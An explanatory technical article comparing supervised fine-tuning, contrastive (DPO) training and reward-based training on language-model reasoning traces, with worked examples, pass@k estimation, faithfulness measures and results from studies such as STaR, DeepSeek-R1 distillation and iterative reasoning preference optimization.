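# Supervised and Contrastive Training on Reasoning Traces, Compared with Reward-Based Training

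## Background: reasoning traces and three ways to train on them

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Developers first train it on a very large body of documents to produce the base model. (Researchers also use "base model" more loosely, for whichever model an experiment starts from.) Further training turns the base model into one that answers questions and works through hard ones in writing first. The text between the question and the final answer is the reasoning trace, or chain of thought.

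Developers use three main methods to train models to write better traces. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of good example traces. Contrastive training trains the model on pairs of traces, one better than the other. Reward-based training, or reinforcement learning, has the model write its own traces and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The first two methods are simpler, and researchers usually compare reward-based methods with them.

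### How a model writes a trace

Models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step, the model processes the question and the text written so far, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program then picks one token, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole trace is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the question and the tokens before it. So for any question, the model defines a probability distribution over all the texts it might write. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called the policy, and all three kinds of training change it.

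Suppose the question is: pens cost £4 for 3; what do 12 cost? The policy spreads its probability over a great many traces, among them these:

- Trace A: 12 ÷ 3 = 4, and 4 × 4 = 16. The answer is £16.
- Trace B: 12 + 4 = 16. The answer is £16.
- Trace C: 12 × 4 = 48. The answer is £48.

Trace A is sound. Trace C treats £4 as the price of one pen. Trace B adds a number of pens to a number of pounds, which is meaningless, and reaches the right price by coincidence, because adding 4 gives the same result as multiplying by 4/3 only when the starting number is 12. For 15 pens, Trace A's method gives £20 and Trace B's gives £19. But for the original 12 pens, a program that compares the final answer with 16 passes both A and B and fails only C.

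### Why writing the steps helps

A language model produces each token with a forward pass through a fixed number of layers, which limits how long a calculation it can do for any single token, however hard the question. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen et al., 2021) attributed the poor arithmetic of models at the time to this limit and proposed a "scratchpad" in which the model writes intermediate results before it answers. For the sum 29 + 57, the training text worked through the schoolbook method digit by digit, including the carries. A model that works this way can use more forward passes on a longer problem, and it can read its earlier results back instead of holding them all internally.

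The models were trained on sums of up to eight digits. Above a certain size, models with a scratchpad solved such sums, and larger ones also did better on nine- and ten-digit sums. Models without a scratchpad failed at every size, and failed completely on the longer sums. But the scratchpad needed enough training data. With only 374 programming tasks to train on, the scratchpad model scored 5% at predicting the output of real Python programs, while the model that answered directly scored 10%.

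Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got a similar effect without training. They placed eight worked examples before the question and compared the results with "standard prompting", where the examples gave answers without steps. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models more than doubled. In a control experiment where the models wrote a row of dots in place of the steps, accuracy stayed near that of standard prompting, so extra tokens alone do not explain the gain. Accuracy also stayed near that level in a second control, where the steps came after the answer.

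Later theoretical work made the argument about the ceiling exact. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied transformers, the architecture behind most language models, with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision. Such a transformer can compute only what very shallow circuits of logic gates can compute if it answers at once. With T written steps, it can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can. With no limit on the number of steps, transformers can simulate any Turing machine, and so any computer program, according to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). These theorems concern what a transformer could do with some setting of its weights, and they do not guarantee that training will find that setting.

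Measurements fit the theory reasonably well. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) tested three models with and without room to write steps. For Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, writing steps raised accuracy on GSM8K from 23.1% to 91.1% and on competition mathematics from 16.8% to 84.3%. The gain was only 4.6 points on MMLU, a broad exam that mostly tests recall, and zero on the ARC science questions, though the model may have seen those questions in training. On writing Python functions, its accuracy fell from 74.4% to 45.7%, while a larger Qwen model gained 23 points on the same test. Wei and colleagues had found benefits only in models of around 100 billion parameters. Later training on worked solutions probably explains much of why a model with 7 billion now gains 68 points on GSM8K.

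The model also answered nearly a quarter of the GSM8K problems with no steps, which matters just as much. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) calculated an upper bound on the number of simple operations a model can run in sequence between one written token and the next. For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, the bound is 11,662. This is a limit set by the architecture, not the amount of reasoning the model does silently. But the pens question takes only two operations, so a model can produce £16 without writing anything down, and a trace that comes before the answer may have had no part in producing it.

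### Three kinds of training

Prompting affects a model's behavior only at inference time, and its results are unstable. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives these limits as the reason the field moved on to training, which changes the model's weights so that it reasons by default.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect questions with good traces and answers, and adjust the weights so that the model becomes more likely to produce each token of those texts. The traces can come from people, from a stronger model (distillation), or from the model itself (rejection sampling). In rejection sampling, the model writes many traces, a check removes the failures, and developers train it on the rest. The quality of the result then depends on the check. Most such checks look only at the final answer, so they would keep Trace B as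 well as Trace A. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* that flawed solutions with right answers enter the training data this way.

Contrastive training adds a bad example by pairing each preferred trace with a rejected one for the same question. The loss (the quantity that training reduces) falls as the preferred trace gains probability relative to the rejected one. The most widely used version, direct preference optimization (DPO), compares each trace's probability with its probability under a fixed copy of the model. Traces A and C are easy to label because their answers differ, but preferring A to B requires reading the steps.

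Reward-based training needs no example traces. The model writes several attempts at each question, a rule scores each one, and the update makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. The score may depend only on the final answer (an outcome reward) or on the steps (a process reward). When a program checks the answer, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) describes such training as reinforcing any trace that yields a correct answer. Traces A and B earn the same reward, and Trace C earns none.

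In practice, these methods are often used in sequence. The open model Olmo 3 was trained by SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, and *Olmo 3* (2025) reports gains at each stage. To learn what any one stage contributes, researchers need a baseline, a simpler method run for comparison. Nye and colleagues compared models trained with a scratchpad to the same models trained without one, and Wei and colleagues compared their prompts with standard prompting. If a reward-trained model solves 70% of a test, the benefit over SFT is the difference between that score and the score SFT would have reached from the same starting model, with the same questions and a similar amount of computing. If the researchers gave the baseline less data or less careful tuning, part of the difference comes from that unequal treatment.

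### Where the traces come from, and how many tries the model gets

A second distinction, which applies to all three methods, is where the traces come from. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) calls training on-policy when the current model wrote the traces, and off-policy when they come from anywhere else. Trace A would be off-policy if it were copied from a textbook, but on-policy if the model in training had generated the same words. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) counts a trace as on-policy only in the round of training in which the model produced it, so a trace that developers store and reuse after the weights have changed is off-policy.

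According to the survey, off-policy traces can show a model behaviour it would not yet reliably produce, while on-policy traces improve it in the situations it gets into by itself. SFT usually trains on traces from people or other models, and reward-based training mostly uses the model's own. A direct comparison of the two methods therefore changes both the update rule and the source of the samples.

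Sampling also complicates the measurement of ability, since the same model may get a question right on one draw and wrong on the next. Accuracy on a single draw is pass@1. More generally, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard way to estimate it. For each question, draw n samples, where n is at least k, and count the correct ones, c. Then

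pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct answer. Averaging over the questions gives the score for the test.

If a model answers the pens question 10 times and reaches £16 twice, then n = 10 and c = 2. For k = 5, there are C(10, 5) = 252 possible groups of answers, and C(8, 5) = 56 of them contain no correct answer, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252 = 0.78. Pass@1 is 0.2. Chen and colleagues show that putting pass@1 into 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup> gives a biased estimate, which here is 0.67. The group-counting formula assumes that the samples are independent draws, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) states explicitly.

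Pass@k can be much higher than pass@1. Codex, the code-writing model that Chen and colleagues introduced, solved 28.8% of their problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. Pass@1 measures how reliably a model finds the answer, while pass@k at large k measures whether it can find the answer at all. A user who can't recognise the correct sample doesn't benefit from the higher pass@k.

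### Right answers and good traces

Every measure so far applies only to answers. Trace quality is separate and has four parts: whether the steps are correct, whether the answer depends on them, whether a reader can check them, and whether they accurately describe what led to the answer.

Trace B fails on the first, and real models produce traces like it at rates that vary a great deal with the problems. Wei and colleagues read 50 traces that had led LaMDA, a Google model, to right answers on GSM8K, and found two that got there by coincidence. When Wang and colleagues had people check solutions by hand, the share of right answers with flawed reasoning rose with the difficulty of the test. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sorted 131 flaws of a small model trained on outcome rewards and found that 22 were numerical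 coincidences. Their example is a model that simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the sixes and correctly gets 1/4. They also tried larger models on 32 questions that the small model had only ever got right by unsound means. The rate of right answers with unsound reasoning was 4 in 29 for GPT-5 and 12 in 25 for o4-mini. Because they picked the questions for this weakness, these rates don't measure everyday use, but they show that larger models are prone to it too.

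Pass@k is especially sensitive to lucky guesses, since one correct answer among k traces is enough to count a question as solved. On a competition test, the ordinary pass@k of Mang and colleagues' small model kept rising with more samples, but a version that also required sound reasoning levelled off at around 64 samples.

Correct steps may still have no effect on the answer. When Mang and colleagues made the same small model answer without any steps, the right answer was among its 64 most probable answers for 33% to 73% of the problems, depending on the test. A model that can already produce £16 without reasoning can write out Trace A without using it. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by cutting the trace short at each token and forcing an answer. If the answer is just as probable after the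 first few words as after the last, the rest of the trace did not affect it.

They distinguish this from checkability, which they test by removing the answer from the trace and giving the rest to a second model, once with the question and once without. A clear and complete trace should lead to the same answer both times. Either property can occur without the other. "Scale the price up to the number of packs" may be a step that the model really relies on, but it gives a reader no calculation to verify. Trace A, if it is decorative, is easy to verify but had no influence on the answer. They acknowledge that their test is lenient, because a trace can pass with some of its steps missing.

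Truthful reporting concerns whether the trace leaves out anything that influenced the answer. Suppose the question included a note that a friend thinks the answer is £16, and the model gave that answer because of the note. Trace A, which doesn't mention the friend, would still have correct, checkable steps, but it would mislead the reader about where the answer came from. Researchers usually group truthful reporting and dependence under the name faithfulness, the degree to which a trace reflects how the model reached its answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should score faithfulness and the validity of the steps directly, because final-answer accuracy gives them almost no way to find out why a model succeeded or failed.

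## The case for training on good traces

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the base model further in the same way it was first trained, but on text that developers have chosen. It needs no reward and no rejected traces, but it needs good examples, so much of the research on it concerns where to get the traces and what a model learns from them.

### The loss and what one update does

For a question x and a target text y, which contains the trace and the answer, the SFT loss is

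L(θ) = −Σ<sub>t</sub> log π<sub>θ</sub>(y<sub>t</sub> | x, y<sub>1</sub>, …, y<sub>t−1</sub>)

Here θ stands for the model's weights and π<sub>θ</sub> for the policy. Each term is the penalty for one token, computed from the probability the model gave it, given the question and the correct tokens before it. In Trace A, the sound solution to the pens question, the token after "12 ÷ 3 =" is "4". If the model gives "4" a probability of 0.5, the penalty is 0.69. At 0.01 the penalty is 4.6, and at 0.99 it is 0.01. Tokens to which the model gave a low probability therefore make up most of the loss.

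The update changes the weights a little in the direction that reduces the loss. The model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary and turns these scores into probabilities. At this position, the gradient pushes the score of "4" up in proportion to 1 − 0.5 and every other token's score down in proportion to that token's probability. If the model were already almost certain of "4", hardly anything would change. All positions share the same weights, so the update also affects what the model writes after "15 ÷ 3 =" and in many other places.

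This gives SFT two advantages over an outcome reward. A trace of 5,000 tokens supplies 5,000 targets, while an outcome reward supplies one number. The model can also learn from a question it would never have solved by itself. But the loss doesn't measure whether a trace is sound, so SFT trains the model on Trace B, which reaches £16 by coincidence, in the same way as it would on a sound trace.

### Traces from people

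Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, had people write the traces. They built GSM8K, a set of 8,500 problems that take two to eight steps each, and asked the writers to explain their work as fully as possible. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models on about 7,500 of the solutions. A model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of the test problems when trained on the full solutions, compared with 5.2% when trained on the answers alone.

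Extrapolating from their results, they estimated that a model would need 10<sup>16</sup> parameters to reach 80% with this training set, but the 7-billion-parameter model in Kurtulush's test scored above 90%. They assumed a fixed training set, and models have since had far more worked solutions to learn from, many written by other models.

### Traces from the model itself

Human solutions are expensive, and many datasets contain only questions and answers. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, found a way for the model to supply the missing traces. Their "Self-Taught Reasoner" starts with a pretrained model, a large set of questions with answers, and about ten worked examples. It then runs in a loop:

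1. The model reads the worked examples and writes a trace and an answer for every question.
2. A program keeps the traces that end in the correct answer.
3. Where the model failed, the program adds the correct answer to the prompt as a hint, and the model tries again. Traces that now reach the answer join the training set, with the hint removed.
4. The developers fine-tune the original model on all the traces kept.
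5. The new model returns to step 1, and the loop continues until accuracy stops rising.

Without the hints, the loop stalls once the model stops solving new questions, because a question it fails adds no trace to the training data. Restarting from the original weights in step 4 limits overfitting.

Zelikman and colleagues ran the loop on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, it scored 36.6% with worked examples in the prompt, 60.0% after fine-tuning on answers alone and 72.5% after STaR. A version of GPT-3 thirty times larger, fine-tuned on answers alone, scored 73.0%. On GSM8K, GPT-J scored only 10.7% after STaR, compared with 5.8% after fine-tuning on answers alone, and the hints contributed almost none of that gain. The model must also be able to solve some questions at the outset, and GPT-2 could not start the loop even on arithmetic.

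Rejection sampling is simpler because it relies on many draws per question instead of hints, and developers often run it only once. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) drew 64 traces per question at a temperature of 0.8, where temperature sets how random the draws are. More draws give the model a better chance of answering harder questions correctly. But when Zelikman and colleagues tried higher temperatures in place of hints, the trained models performed worse, because more of the right answers followed from wrong reasoning. On arithmetic, the written steps became nonsense.

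Both loops are closely related to reward-based training. If a trace gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the gradient of the expected reward is the average, over the model's own traces, of the reward times the gradient of the trace's log-probability. Failed traces contribute nothing to this average, and successful ones become more likely, as in SFT on the filtered set. STaR only approximates this gradient, because it takes the model's most probable trace for each question and makes several updates on the same batch.

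STaR is still in use. *EpiCaR* (2026) uses it as the main iterative baseline and describes it as often harming calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Cobbe and colleagues had seen a similar effect when training on human solutions. As they repeated the same data, the model became overconfident. Its single-try accuracy kept rising, but the number of problems it solved at least once in 100 tries fell.

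### Traces from a stronger model

The best results for SFT come from distillation. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained a large reasoning model called R1 with reinforcement learning, then used R1 to generate training text for smaller models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares distillation with reinforcement learning on the same open base model, Qwen2.5-32B. In one run, the model was trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science questions for more than 10,000 steps. In the other, it was fine-tuned on 800,000 samples from R1, with no reinforcement learning.

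| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| SFT on R1's traces | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

The reinforcement learning run used 512 traces per step, so the model trained on more than five million of its own traces. The distilled model trained on its 800,000 samples two or three times and scored 26 points higher on AIME than the reinforcement learning model. Even a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9% on AIME, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models.

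This is strong evidence about how to make a good small model with the least compute when a better model already exists. It is weaker evidence about the two methods themselves, because the distilled model learned from traces written by R1, a far more capable model. Training R1 and its forerunner R1-Zero took 142,000 GPU-hours, while creating the SFT data took 5,000. DeepSeek's researchers concluded that going beyond existing abilities may still require larger-scale reinforcement learning. They also expected that adding reinforcement learning after distillation would improve the small models substantially, but did not try it.

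### A thousand traces or a million

Distillation can work with far fewer than 800,000 traces. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 traces from R1, and its AIME 2024 score rose from 16.7% to 56.7%. They got similar gains with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, here fewer than 5% of the total.

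Two other projects of the time, s1 and LIMO, used only about a thousand examples. The s1 team chose its 1,000 questions for difficulty, diversity and quality. In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on a later version of the s1 set. The model reached 64.4% on AIME 2024 and 94.1% on MATH-500. It came within about eight points of DeepSeek's distilled model on AIME and matched it on MATH-500, although DeepSeek and Hwang's team started from different versions of Qwen and ran their own tests.

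OpenThoughts took the opposite approach and released 1.2 million traces. Hwang and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B-Base, on 100,000 of them and, separately, on the 1,000 s1 examples. The model averaged 65.8% over three tests with the larger set and 63.9% with the smaller, a gain of 1.9 points from 100 times as many traces.

A thousand solutions can't teach much mathematics, so the model must already have had most of the knowledge. The traces showed it how to work at length, check its steps, and try again. Li and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the success of LoRA, which earlier studies had found to be poor at adding knowledge. Whether such training adds ability or only brings out existing ability is a separate dispute.

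### Traces against answers alone

If a thousand well-chosen questions are enough, the benefit might come from their answers rather than the traces. *From Evidence to Judgment* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a task outside mathematics. The model must answer a question or decline to, using several retrieved documents that may contradict each other or lack the answer. In the training traces, it first judges each document and then names the type of conflict among them. The researchers fine-tuned two models on 862 examples with these traces, and again on the same examples with only the final response.

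They scored refusals with F1, which is high only if the model refuses when it should and rarely refuses otherwise. With a short prompt, training on traces raised F1 from 79.6 to 93.4 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 74.3 to 88.1 for Qwen2.5-7B. The rate at which the models gave the correct answer as their own conclusion rose by only 1.7 and 7.3 points, respectively. Training therefore mostly improved how well the models decided whether the evidence allowed an answer.

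The traces also included a label for every document and every conflict, which the answer-only training lacked. The models trained on traces also got a few dozen extra examples and separate exercises on the labels. Part of the 14 points may therefore come from the labels themselves. A stricter baseline would test this by teaching the same labels without arranging them into a trace, an experiment Mishra and colleagues list as future work.

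### What the student copies

Li and colleagues damaged their training traces to see which kinds of damage mattered. They started with 4,618 traces with correct answers from QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each damaged version and averaged its accuracy over four mathematics tests.

| Training traces | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.2 |
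| Correct traces, undamaged | 66.3 |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| 50% of digits replaced at random | 64.2 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All sentences with "wait" and similar words removed | 63.0 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, only the final write-up kept | 49.5 |
| All steps swapped for steps from other traces | 44.5 |

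Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters but the content of its steps hardly does. Their results on structure are convincing. A model trained on shuffled steps learned to use phrases like "Wait" and "Alternatively" without learning their function. More than 92% of its responses opened with such a phrase, when there was nothing yet to reconsider.

A less surprising explanation for the results on content is that SFT averages out scattered errors, provided the truth remains the most common pattern. If 70% of the digits are random, the correct digit still appears about 37% of the time (30% untouched, plus a tenth of the rest), and each wrong digit appears only 7% of the time. A model that fits these data well and picks its most probable token will still write the correct digit. When every digit is random, all ten are equally likely, and accuracy collapses. The traces with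 wrong answers also fit this explanation, since a long solution can go wrong in one place and be correct everywhere else. Some of the smaller differences are also within noise, because AIME has 30 questions and each one moves the score by 3.3 points.

Chandra and colleagues found that training on a model's wrong-answer traces can beat training on correct solutions written by people. They had Gemma-2-27B write solutions, separated those with right answers from those with wrong answers, and trained smaller models on each group. On GSM8K, Gemma-2-2B reached 29% with human solutions, 38% with right-answer traces and 40% with wrong-answer traces. On the harder MATH-500 test, the figures were 17%, 23% and 19%. These are the best scores from each training run, which inflates the results for all three kinds of data.

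Their explanation is that a model learns more easily from text resembling its own. At the start of training on MATH, the loss was 0.86 on human solutions and about 0.57 on Gemma's, whether the answers were right or wrong. To test the explanation directly, they had the 27-billion-parameter model paraphrase the human solutions without changing the mathematics. Training on the paraphrases raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 17% to 20% for the 2-billion-parameter model and from 30% to 37% for the 9-billion-parameter model.

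However, familiar style does not make up for bad reasoning. The researchers also had Gemma write solutions that were wrong throughout, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed them with right-answer traces. When these solutions made up 25% of the training set, the small model scored 18% on MATH-500. When they made up all of it, the model scored 8%, below its 12% before training. The starting loss was as low as for the good traces. In Countdown, a puzzle that requires combining given numbers to reach an exact target, the same model scored 36% after training on right-answer traces and only 16% after training on wrong-answer traces. Correct traces are usually better than wrong ones from the same writer, and the advantage is largest on tasks where a single mistake makes the result wrong.

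Hwang and colleagues found that a student can also learn from incomplete traces. They cut a block from the middle of each trace, about 20% of all tokens. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, trained on the shortened s1 set, averaged 75.2% over three tests, against 73.5% with full traces. Two smaller models trained on OpenThoughts gained one to two points from the same cut. By contrast, accuracy fell four points when Li and colleagues deleted a third of the steps. One likely reason is that scattered deletions break the argument in many places rather than one. Gains of one or two points are small, so it is safer to conclude only that removing the middle did not reduce accuracy. The shortened traces would still be harder to check, because part of the reasoning is missing.

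### Errors that compound

During SFT, the model always predicts the next token from correct earlier tokens. When it generates a trace on its own, it predicts from tokens it wrote itself, and any mistakes in them may lead to situations that no training trace contained. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. If each step is right with probability 0.99 and a single error spoils the result, a 100-step trace succeeds with probability 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.37. Cobbe and colleagues described this problem in 2021, writing that models had no way to correct their own errors and that solutions that went off course quickly became unrecoverable.

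Their remedy was to draw 100 solutions and have a second model, trained to judge correctness, choose one. This improved accuracy about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size. Another remedy is to train on traces in which the writer makes mistakes and corrects them. If the model catches half of its errors, its effective accuracy per step becomes 0.995 and its chance of success rises to 0.61. Results from Li and colleagues support this approach. Training on short, tidy solutions from an existing mathematics collection lowered the model's MATH-500 score from 84.8% to 70.4%, while training on long traces with dead ends and corrections raised it to 89.2%. The two sets also differ in length and authorship, so the corrections may not account for the whole difference.

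### Lucky traces

An answer-only filter lets through more traces like Trace B when the answer is easier to guess. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 30% of questions and guesses on the rest. With five options, a fifth of the guesses are correct, so the filter keeps sound traces for 30% of the questions and guesses for another 14%. Nearly a third of the training set is then unsound. If the answer can be any number, far fewer guesses pass. Zelikman and colleagues warned that yes-or-no questions would produce many poor traces, and left filtering them as an open problem.

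Their hints carry a related risk, because a model that is given the answer can write a justification that doesn't support it. Some of STaR's traces on CommonsenseQA stated that the answer must have a certain property, asserted that the chosen option had it, and gave no further reasoning. Even so, for questions that the model had solved both before and after training, human raters tended to prefer the later traces.

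Flawed reasoning can also reach the right answer in free-form mathematics. Chandra and colleagues read ten right-answer traces each from Gemma and Qwen, and judged four of Gemma's and two of Qwen's fundamentally flawed. In one, the model had to count the ways to choose a course programme. It counted some combinations twice but still reached the correct total of 9. With only ten traces per model, these rates are rough.

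One remedy is to check the intermediate results. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Execution Supervision Promotes General Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built a set of 2.6 million traces in which a model describes a program's execution step by step. For the algorithmic tasks, they compared the intermediate values of variables with a log of the real execution and discarded traces that disagreed. A trace that reached the right answer by luck would rarely pass this check. For the 1.2 million mathematical traces, they checked only the final result. Further training on the whole set raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score on nine mathematics tests from 57.4% to 64.8%, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's by only about one point. Both comparisons are with models that were not trained on the 19 billion extra tokens, so they don't isolate the effect of checking the steps.

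### Copied length

Students also learn the length of their teacher's traces. The model that Li and colleagues trained on long traces wrote about 15,900 tokens per AIME question, up from 825 before training, and its accuracy more than doubled. But a student trained on traces with two thirds of the steps deleted was no more accurate than the original model, even though it wrote nine times as much and used "wait" and similar words 45 times as often.

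Researchers disagree about how long training traces should be. In their survey of reasoning SFT, Yu and colleagues cite several studies in which longer traces worked better, and one in which accuracy rose with length and then fell. In that study, the best length increased with task difficulty and decreased as the model became more capable. This would explain some of the disagreement, since a length that suits a weak model on hard questions would be too long for a strong model on easy ones. Hwang and colleagues shortened the training text without losing accuracy by cutting the middle of each trace.

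### When the teacher is too far from the student

A small model may be unable to follow a much stronger one's traces. Li and colleagues trained eight student models on the same 17,000 R1 traces. Seven improved noticeably, but by very different amounts. Llama-3.1-8B gained little on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems. Before training, it had solved fewer than 10% of them, even when one correct answer in eight attempts counted as a success. Other students that gained little also benefited little from repeated attempts, which suggests that SFT works best when the model can already find good solutions.

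A student may still be able to learn from a distant teacher if it trains on many more examples. DeepSeek trained the same Llama model on its 800,000 samples, and the resulting model scored 50.4% on AIME 2024 and 89.1% on MATH-500.

Developers can also make the traces more like what the student would write itself. Paraphrasing does this for human solutions, and Yu and colleagues describe several alternatives. Some researchers collect many responses from a teacher and choose the ones to which the student already gives the highest probability. Others show the student a reference solution and have it write its own version, or ask a stronger model to correct a student's faulty steps with as few changes as possible. On-policy distillation goes further by having the student write the whole trace while the teacher supplies a target for each token. This also addresses exposure bias, because the student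 trains on the kind of text it will later have to continue.

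## The case for training on good and bad traces together

Rejection sampling discards every trace that fails the check, which on hard questions can be most of what the model wrote. Supporters of contrastive training argue that these failures provide information without paying for more data, since developers have already paid to generate and grade them. They also argue that SFT works less well without the failures because its loss only trains the model to copy the texts it is given.

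In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model from Meta, only on its own GSM8K solutions that reached the right answer. Its wrong solutions to the same questions also became more probable, and stayed almost as probable as the right ones. Right and wrong solutions to a question share a format, a vocabulary and often several correct steps, so an update that makes one more probable will usually make the other more probable too.

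### From a reward to a loss on pairs

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the most widely used contrastive loss from a reward-based objective. Suppose each trace y for a question x has a reward r(x, y). Developers want a policy π that earns a high average reward but stays close to a fixed reference model π<sub>ref</sub>, usually the model after SFT:

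maximize E<sub>y∼π</sub>[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π<sub>ref</sub>)

The first term is the average reward of traces sampled from π. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π/π<sub>ref</sub>) over those same traces. The divergence is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they become more different. The constant β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference model.

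Some algebra turns the whole expression into β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π\*), where

π\*(y | x) = π<sub>ref</sub>(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Only the KL term now depends on π, and it reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π\*. The best policy therefore takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each one by exp(r/β), up to a common factor. If the sound Trace A earns 1 and the wrong-answer Trace C earns 0, the odds of A over C grow by a factor of 2.7 when β is 1, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

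Computing Z(x) would require a sum over every text the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues avoid this by solving the equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π\*(y | x) / π<sub>ref</sub>(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

They then assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which a judge prefers trace y<sub>w</sub> to trace y<sub>l</sub> with probability σ(r(x, y<sub>w</sub>) − r(x, y<sub>l</sub>)). The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>) turns any number into a probability. Z(x) depends only on the question, so it cancels in the subtraction. Putting the policy in training, π<sub>θ</sub>, in place of π\* and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss for one pair:

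L<sub>DPO</sub>(θ) = −log σ( β log [π<sub>θ</sub>(y<sub>w</sub> | x) / π<sub>ref</sub>(y<sub>w</sub> | x)] − β log [π<sub>θ</sub>(y<sub>l</sub> | x) / π<sub>ref</sub>(y<sub>l</sub> | x)] )

Developers can minimize this loss on a fixed set of labelled pairs, without a separate reward model or sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues tested it on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. It was not yet known whether it would work for long reasoning.

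### What the loss does to Traces A, B and C

Trace A is preferred and Trace C is rejected. When training starts, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both logarithms in the loss are zero, σ(0) is 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles A's probability and halves C's, the loss falls to 0.63 at a β of 0.1.

The gradient raises the log-probability of the good trace, A, and lowers that of the bad trace, C. It is larger the more strongly the current model ranks C above A, so updates are large at first and shrink as the two traces separate. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, removing this weighting could cause the model to degenerate. The loss also depends only on the gap between the traces' log-probabilities, so it can fall while A becomes less probable, provided C's log-probability falls faster. Researchers call this likelihood displacement.

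Both traces begin with "12", so the upward and downward changes to that token's probability cancel. At the next token, the update favours "÷" over "×". It also lowers the probability of everything else in Trace C, including "The answer is £48", which is a sensible thing to write after calculating 48.

Trace B reaches £16 by adding pens to pounds. It passes the answer check, so it can enter a pair only as the preferred trace, and if a program pairs it with C, training will make it more probable. No pair built from final answers can rank A above B. More varied questions would help a little. B's method gives the wrong price for 15 pens, so a trace that used it on that question would be the rejected one.

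### Repeated rounds and an added SFT term

Plain DPO gave disappointing results on reasoning, and researchers spent much of 2024 repairing it. Pang and colleagues made two changes. The first was to work in rounds. In each round on GSM8K, the model wrote 30 solutions per question, and a program paired right answers with wrong ones, up to ten pairs per question. The trained model then wrote the solutions for the next round and served as its reference model. The second change was an SFT term for the preferred trace:

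L = L<sub>DPO</sub> − α log π<sub>θ</sub>(y<sub>w</sub> | x) / |y<sub>w</sub>|

Here |y<sub>w</sub>| is the length of the preferred trace in tokens, and α, which they set to 1, balances the two parts. During training, the probability of the preferred GSM8K solutions fell with plain DPO but rose with the extra term.

| Training of Llama-2-70B-chat | GSM8K (%) | ARC-Challenge (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
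| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on the preferred traces | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| SFT on the preferred traces, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
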